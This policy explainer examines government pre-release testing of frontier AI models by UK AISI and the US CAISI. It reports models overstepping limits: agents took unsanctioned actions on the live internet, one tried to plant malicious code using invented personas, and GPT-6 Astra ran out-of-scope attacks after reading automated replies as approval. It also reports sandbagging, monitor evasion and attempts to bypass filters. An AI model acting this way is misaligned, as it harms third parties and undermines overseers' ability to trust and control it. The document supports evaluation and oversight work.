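# Government testing of unreleased AI models as a substitute for building them

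## What a government may need to know about a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write computer code, summarise a legal file and solve a mathematics problem, whereas older AI programs each did a single job. Most frontier models are large language models, according to *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make the best-known ones.

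A government that wants to understand frontier models can build one itself, with public money and staff, or persuade companies to let its experts examine theirs. Britain and the United States have chosen to examine companies' models, through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test models before release under voluntary agreements. Examining a model costs far less than building one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Whether a government can learn enough from examining models depends on what it wants to know and how much outsiders can see of how a model was made.

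### How companies make a frontier model

Developers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. In pretraining, they feed this data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes mistakes. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run, alter and inspect the model. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a "base model" that has absorbed a great deal of information but needs more work before the developer can sell it.

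In post-training, developers use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples they have chosen, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or on something a computer can verify, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers alternate between this training and their own tests until they are satisfied with the results.

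During training, the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes evaluations of several such "snapshots" before a final judgement on the release version. (A system card is the document on tests and risks that a company publishes with a model.) Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Safeguards come partly from training the model to refuse certain requests, and partly from software around the model, such as a filter that blocks a dangerous question or its answer.

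A company's own staff often use a model before customers do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Astra models had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and then go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents. Public release comes after this internal deployment, followed by monitoring and updates.

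Government testers usually get a model shortly before release, after the company has begun using it internally. The record is incomplete because many companies don't disclose how long outsiders had. The fullest list is a blog post, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked against the companies' documents. UK AISI got an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. It had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while CAISI had one week with each Opus model. Some outsiders have started much earlier. Those whom OpenAI asked to attack GPT-4o in 2024 saw snapshots from different stages of training, beginning about two and a half months before launch. But the typical government team on this list saw the last days of a process that had run for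 months, after the company had made most of the decisions that shape a model.

### Five questions

"First-hand understanding" is a loose phrase. A government that asks for it may want the answer to any of these:

1. What can this model do?
2. Do its safeguards hold?
3. Does it behave as intended when nobody is checking?
4. What will the next models do, and when?
5. How do companies make such systems, in enough detail to write rules, check a company's claims or run a public project?

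Most government testing aims at the first. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems", and describes evaluations that measure capabilities which may pose risks. These are hard to measure because a tester has to get the model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools or further training, a process known as elicitation. A low score may reflect a weak model or poor elicitation. Even the maker can be unsure. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, but concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold.

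A government may also need to know whether a model's safeguards work, because effective refusals and filters may make a model safe to sell even if it has a dangerous ability. UK AISI attacked the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, with access that included helpful-only versions, and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that led to fixes, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The access mattered because someone who can query only the finished product cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

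It is hard to test how a model behaves when nobody is checking, because the test is itself a check. A model may recognise that it is in a test (evaluation awareness) or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could underperform on evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This shows that Astra can do so when instructed, but is little evidence that it is inclined to. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. Still, a clean test result is weaker evidence if the model could have faked it. Some of the better evidence comes from ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored the internal use of Claude Opus 5, it found occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately.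 These attempts appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Behaviour that rare is much easier to find in a company's daily traffic than in a week of outside tests.

The question about future models matters to governments because most of their decisions take years. Public evidence does little to answer it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out four scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to accelerating progress. It also describes how, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from model size. This makes forecasting harder for outsiders, who can detect a bigger training run from the chips and buildings it needs but can't detect a better post-training method that way. Companies can track how abilities rise from one checkpoint to the next, and Anthropic uses that trend in its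 assessments, whereas a government that tests only finished models gets one measurement per release.

Companies publish little about how they make these systems. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Opus 5 as a mix of public web material, public and private datasets and text from other models, and adds a few lines on cleaning methods and its web crawler. The corresponding part of OpenAI's card for Astra has one sentence on training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate the most advanced models, and least about models that are never released outside the company, though it accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding this information.

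How much detail a government needs depends heavily on its purpose. To write a sensible rule, an official has to know the stages of development and what a company could measure or record at each. Checking a company's claims takes more detail. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask for auditors to see training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff, because risk also arises from hardware and management, and a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. A public project to build a model needs the most, because it requires practical skill as well as documents. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that fine-tuning alone typically requires exactly configured code and settings that developers pick after extensive testing, often over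 weeks or months.

Few public bodies need all of this. A security agency deciding whether to warn hospitals and banks about a new model needs to know within the month what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, but it does not need to know about the training data. A legislature drafting disclosure duties can do without any particular model's score, but it will write bad law if it misunderstands how companies train and use these systems. A finance ministry considering whether to build a national laboratory would also want a forecast, since the laboratory's first model might arrive years after the decision.

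### Four kinds of access

What an outsider can learn about a model depends on what the company gives them access to. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The worry that a model panders to its users' politics, telling conservatives one thing and liberals another, can illustrate all four.

A tester with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. She can ask the same question first as a conservative and then as a liberal to see whether the answer changes with the user's politics. If it does, she has found the fault, but matching answers show only that the fault did not appear in the questions she thought to ask.

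Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. A tester could then see whether these probabilities differ between two users, even when the answers they receive might be identical.

With white-box access, a tester can examine the whole model, including its weights, its activations (the values inside the network as it processes a text) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result). Casper and colleagues suggest using a classifier, a simple program, to predict from the activations whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not register the difference, and this failure is stronger evidence than many matching answers to the two groups of users.

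Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, internal test results and staff who can explain them. A tester could look up whose judgements went into the training, and if that group was unrepresentative, its makeup would suggest which biases to look for. Other kinds of access do not include this information. Even someone with all of the model's weights would not have the training data.

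Papers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, counts fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the formula that defines what counts as an error) as white-box. A "grey-box" test therefore may or may not have included retraining the model to bring out abilities that its safety training had hidden.

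Access also affects the choice between examining a model and building one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch, resource constraints aside. Those constraints are large, given the chips involved. The paper also defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, on the sensible ground that it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. Its further claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice looks too strong now that OpenAI has shown a model can hide its abilities when told to.

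### Three access levels

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not settle what counts as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to work, and includes everything in the level before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
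|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box queries, including to checkpoints and a helpful-only version; the model's written reasoning; power to switch filters off | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; control over how the model picks words; output probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to the filters |
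| Information | Sensitive topics included in or excluded from the training data; the model's standing instructions; the company's assertions about its own tests; a description of safeguards and their performance | Settings and tool connections; a detailed description of the company's test methods | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds; rules for staff access |
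| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change, or a release decision that hangs on the results |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the European code: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They admit they worked from public information and that others may read the code differently.

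The row on time fits actual practice worst. AL1 calls for twenty business days, but the UK AISI testing windows on miclchen's list run from three working days to eight days. Governments have sometimes done better than AL1 on access to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have given scores from their safety filters to UK AISI and CAISI, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL2. The same test can therefore reach AL2 on access and fall short of AL1 on time, so a single label for the whole test would mislead. AL3 was still largely a proposal in January 2026, when, by their account, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

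The similar-sounding AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 to AAL-4, measure something else, namely how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

Charnock and colleagues designed their scheme for tests of dangerous capabilities, and it is better suited to finding out what a model can do than to answering the other questions on the list. Even AL3 access does not cover how the company allocates its computing power or what it plans for the next training run. A government with AL3 access could learn a great deal about one model and still have little information about its successor.

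## How the British and American governments test unreleased models

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can make a company hand over an unreleased model, and access can be withdrawn, as British access was in September 2026. Outsiders know the American agreements mainly from press releases and news reports, so some basic matters are unclear, such as whether testers ever hold a model's weights.

### How the two institutes began

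Both governments founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023. The American one was set up that November under an executive order by President Biden, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its early job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and run a consortium on responsible development.

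The American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, as MeriTalk reports in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The institute would get each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for American lawmakers. The agreements made no provision for telling the public about the tests, and they didn't cover every frontier developer.

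In November 2024 the British and American institutes reported on their first joint test, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST still lists a joint pre-deployment test among its work. Joint testing is useful when a low score may reflect poor elicitation, because a second team may get better results from the same model.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute CAISI and complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". (Britain also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name.) The Commerce Department told CAISI to sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks and look for back doors in foreign systems. CAISI has since evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

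According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the centre's core work hardly changed, and in May 2026 it was still testing frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical-weapons risks. But the Congressional Research Service describes a shift in federal policy from safety, which includes aligning a model with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. A government with those priorities may put less effort into finding out whether a model behaves as intended when nobody is checking.

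CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the post after four days in 2026. Tom's Hardware relays a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. His departure deprived the centre of someone who had seen how two frontier companies make models, which is knowledge a testing agreement doesn't supply. Chris Fall succeeded him, but CAISI still had no permanent legal standing in May 2026 because Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would grant it.

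The centre has since changed its name again, and its web page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It probably did so because of a presidential directive for federal agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI remains the more familiar name.

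### Budgets

UK AISI has far more money than its American counterpart. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for the American body, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. The £240 million is probably meant to last several years, since it would cover more than three and a half at that rate. A leading AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, so AISI would need several years' money to pay for one and would have nothing left for testing.

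In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice AISI's present annual budget. The same Budget includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports. The unit will investigate incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, go rogue.

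Some of the new British work will depend on the companies that AISI tests. The government is spending £165 million on a biosecurity initiative, and OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the trade association techUK. The companies may therefore contribute more than the government. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argues that Britain cannot "rely entirely on technology built overseas". But the Budget's £140 million for "sovereign" AI goes to promising British companies rather than to a frontier model of the government's own.

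### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Meta, which also develops advanced models, was not among the five companies.

The fullest official account is a NIST press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to the release, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This access matters a good deal for measuring dangerous abilities, because testers can learn little about what a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses every question about them. Staff from other parts of government may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce,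 a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations in CAISI's 2025 brief.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover tests after release, and NIST does not give a separate number for each kind. The number of evaluations also may not equal the number of models tested. Officials did not name the models or explain what they had renegotiated, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* (2026), a Romanian news report that draws on Euronews. OpenAI confirmed that it had supplied GPT-5.5 for national-security testing before release.

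### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

A month later, the White House set up a second route when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. According to a legal analysis, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), models that can find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, prompted the order.

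The order gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process was to measure models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides which models cross it. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. These partners might be companies that run critical infrastructure.

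NIST has only a consulting role in designing this process, and the order does not list it among the bodies the NSA director should consult on whether a model is covered. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

News reports often describe the access as 30 days before public release. The order provides for "up to" 30 days before release to trusted partners, so a company that offered three days would still comply. An earlier draft reportedly had 90 days. The full 30 days would only roughly match the minimum in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, but it would be a large improvement on the week that CAISI had with Anthropic's Opus models.

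The order is also much narrower than CAISI's agreements. Its threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave expert help with a biological weapon could fall outside the order. The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be narrow, or the review may be too short to reveal the risks.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports. Officials briefed industry staff on it the next day. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met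 officials, and the White House announced no agreements afterwards.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. Forlini's Fortune article, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), reported the same. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

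Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, since developers could train their models on its questions and hostile states could learn what worries the NSA. These reasons apply less to the procedural rules on confidentiality, staff vetting and intellectual property that Axios expected the framework to contain. By September a coalition from the left and right was demanding publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that the big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

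The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, raised a different objection on 9 October in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The article criticises an arrangement in which the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes assessments by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on AI companies for money, and asks NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. It accepts that adding an assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. These advantages help more with resources than with time, which is short when a review lasts at most 30 days.

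More rules may follow. In late September several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety principles, and on 4 October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to recommend, by the start of February 2027, how to oversee the technology. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the force's head, Jay Clayton, is considering requiring developers to report incidents. Officials could then learn about failures inside a company that a pre-release test would miss. For instance, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during the company's own testing between May and August 2026.

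### One test from start to finish

Suppose an American company is developing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. During development, it can ask the government whether the NSA will treat the model as covered. The threshold is classified, so a company outside the process can only guess whether its model meets it. If the model is covered, the company may offer access under the order. It may also send the model to CAISI under its own agreement, and to UK AISI.

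The company gives testers access to the model, often to a version with weaker safeguards or none. It may also share scores from its safety filters, which show how close a request came to being blocked. Models tend to arrive only days before launch, so testers must have their questions and software ready beforehand.

CAISI tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and specialists from other agencies can take part. The NSA's classified benchmark measures only cyber capability. It is unclear how the two American routes fit together, and a company could go through both. UK AISI also tests models' safeguards by attacking them.

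DualChem, a recent benchmark that CAISI developed with the company Scale AI, gives some idea of the questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts wrote or chose 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. A question might be how to synthesise a protein, a process that could yield a good material or a bad one. The benchmark is meant to measure how much a model adds to what a novice already knows, which researchers call "uplift", and whether the model refuses when the risk outweighs the benefit. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without the skill that the test measures.

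*Feedback.* Testers tell the company what they have found. Under the order, the government shares its cyber assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials may withhold some. NIST says the agreements with CAISI are meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a company may ignore the advice. Some have acted on it, as OpenAI did when UK AISI found weaknesses in its safeguards. But the timing of the tests limits which repairs are possible. A company can adjust a filter within days, but fixing a fault that comes from the training data might take months.

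The company decides whether to release the model. The order expressly rules out using its provisions to create a licensing or "preclearance" requirement, so even a terrible test result does not legally block a launch. In practice, Mondaq suggests, taking part in testing may prove close to mandatory, because staying out could hurt a company's reputation and invite national-security scrutiny. The administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

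Much of what the public learns about these tests comes from the company's own system card. CAISI also used to publish reports on its model reviews, but in June 2026 White House officials told it to pause publication while agencies put the order into effect, Gizmodo reported, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results within government. Outsiders may therefore know that a test took place but have only the company's description of how it went.

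### Weights, training data and internal research

The public documents are most specific about access to the model itself and have little on anything else. A comparison of the two American arrangements makes this clear:

| | CAISI's agreements, as NIST describes them | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Models before and after release, for national-security capabilities and risks | "Covered frontier models", by cyber capability |
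| Length of access | No figure | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Safeguards | Often reduced or removed | Nothing specific |
| Weights | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Training data | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Company's internal research | Joint and "targeted" research, but no stated access to the company's own | Nothing specific |
| Protection of company secrets | Nothing specific | Confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, intellectual-property and nondisclosure rules |

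The agreements may go further than the press release. But "provide CAISI with models" does not necessarily mean that CAISI receives the weights, since a company can let testers use a model with its safeguards off while keeping the weights on its own servers.

Classified testing might change this. A secure government network cut off from the internet can't send questions to a company's ordinary servers, so the model would have to run inside the secure environment. The weights could be copied to government machines, or the company could run the model on approved machines of its own. NIST does not specify which. According to Mondaq, the order left the protection of weights and trade secrets to be worked out later. The August framework may therefore settle the question, but only the companies and agencies involved would know the answer.

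The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the framework may face more probing questions about their training data, model architecture and the results of their own tests, but the order does not oblige them to answer. Their answers would also help only with models that are already close to release. To learn what is coming next year, officials need to hear about research that has not yet produced a model.

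### The institutes' own case

NIST says CAISI's agreements ensure "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities" and of how the United States compares with other countries. Fall, CAISI's director, says "independent, rigorous measurement science" is essential to understanding frontier AI and its implications for national security.

The best support for this claim is that CAISI works with several companies at once. OpenAI can study its own unreleased model in far more depth than any government tester, but it can't normally study Google's until Google releases it. CAISI can have early access to both, so it can ask each model the same questions and notice when an ability that first appeared in one company's model appears in another's. If three companies' models reach a dangerous level within a few months of each other, the cause is probably a general advance, and restricting one of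 the models won't help for long. Neither building a public model nor placing an evaluator inside a single company would reveal this.

Government testers also bring knowledge that companies lack. An intelligence agency may know which networks are vulnerable or what an enemy weapons programme is short of, so it can judge whether a model's answer would make a real difference. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI's technical and national-security expertise complements the company's own testing. Her claim is plausible, though she has an interest in good relations with the government.

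Officials also learn about models by using them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An analyst who uses a model every day will find strengths and odd failures that a one-week test misses, though mostly after the model is in service.

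Unequal access limits how well testers can compare companies' models. NIST says companies "frequently" supply models with weaker safeguards, so some tests must have gone ahead with the safeguards in place. If one company supplies its model without safeguards and another supplies its model with them, a difference in scores may come from the safeguards. Unequal testing time has a similar effect, because testers usually get more out of a model the longer they work with it. CAISI could correct for some of this if it recorded the conditions of each test, but outsiders can't check whether it has done so while the reports remain unpublished.

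The claim is also limited to what models can do. CAISI could run another 40 evaluations on the same terms and learn much more about the models on the market, but it still couldn't describe how developers made them.

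## What tests on a finished model can show

Tests on finished models have shown the British government in detail what frontier models can do, especially in hacking. The best recent evidence comes from Britain because UK AISI has kept publishing its results since the White House told CAISI to pause.

### What UK AISI found in 2026

AISI tests hacking partly on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model works towards a goal by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

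By May, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The checkpoint also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had got stuck. Nobody was defending either range, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. In April, AISI had therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access.

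AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A setup error had started the models further inside the network than AISI intended. There was also no security team to respond to the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

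The British government could use this result at once without knowing how OpenAI had trained the models. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and the Prime Minister received the findings before a speech on keeping AI under human control.

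AISI has also learned how models behave, once by accident. In July 2026 it was comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking, so the agents hadn't escaped from anything.

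In September AISI reported on similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, this time in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

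AISI's findings outside hacking are less dramatic but also useful. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government press release from December 2025, says that models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. It also says that safeguards had improved, with the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rising from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

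### What ten attempts can establish

Most of these results rest on few attempts. A model that finishes a range 3 times in 10 might have a much higher or lower success rate if AISI ran it a thousand times. The last column of this table gives a 95% confidence interval for each true success rate, calculated with Wilson's method. Intervals made this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.

| Range and model | Successes | True rates that fit |
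|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones, newer Mythos checkpoint (May) | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Cooling Tower, newer Mythos checkpoint (May) | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes between the first two rows is only weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. If nine successes were spread at random over twenty attempts, the second ten attempts would include six or more of them almost one time in five. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never finished, adds to the evidence. A difference of one success means nothing at this scale. AISI first credited GPT-5.5 with 2 of 10 on The Last Ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber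 evaluation*, and in May with 3 of 10.

Small samples are a bigger problem when testers are looking for bad behaviour and find none. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest plausible rate of misbehaviour. After 10 runs without misbehaviour, the true rate could still be nearly 30%, and after 300 it could be 1%.

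Anthropic found attempts by Claude Opus 5 to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A tester would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

The July incident shows that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. Five of the seven models did nothing unsanctioned, but they had only 44 runs in total, about nine each. A model with nine clean runs could still misbehave more than a quarter of the time, and Mythos 5 misbehaved in only about a fifth of its runs (9 of 43). AISI's data therefore can't establish that any one of those five is safer than Mythos 5.

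The arithmetic also assumes that runs are independent. These nine runs were linked, so they provide less information than nine independent runs would. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity.

Even a large test may miss failures that would occur many times in use. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, supposes in its essay *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* that a developer could test a model on about 0.1% as many inputs as it will meet in use. At that ratio, a failure that would occur 1,000 times in use turns up once in testing on average, and testers have a 37% chance of missing it. They have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that would occur 100 times in use. These figures assume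 that the test inputs resemble the real ones.

### Scores as lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that solves a problem fairly has shown that it can solve it, but a model that fails may have an ability that the testers didn't elicit.

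AISI's results show how much a model's score can depend on how many tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, the tester lets it use. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. On a set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million so that it can compare new models with old ones. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that cap. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt, so the capped results had underestimated what it could do.

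Larger budgets take time. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is enough for one batch of runs of that length in parallel, but hardly enough for a second batch to correct mistakes in the first. Other testers also have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed on five business days with Astra and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio had already narrowed the scope of its assessment.

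Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion has a practical limit, because if skilled testers with a helpful-only model and a generous budget fail repeatedly, a large hidden ability becomes less likely, and an official may reasonably act on that. But the testers can't say how much less likely, and the result may not last. AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was wrong, although few people outside the companies knew more about how well models could hack.

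### Cheating

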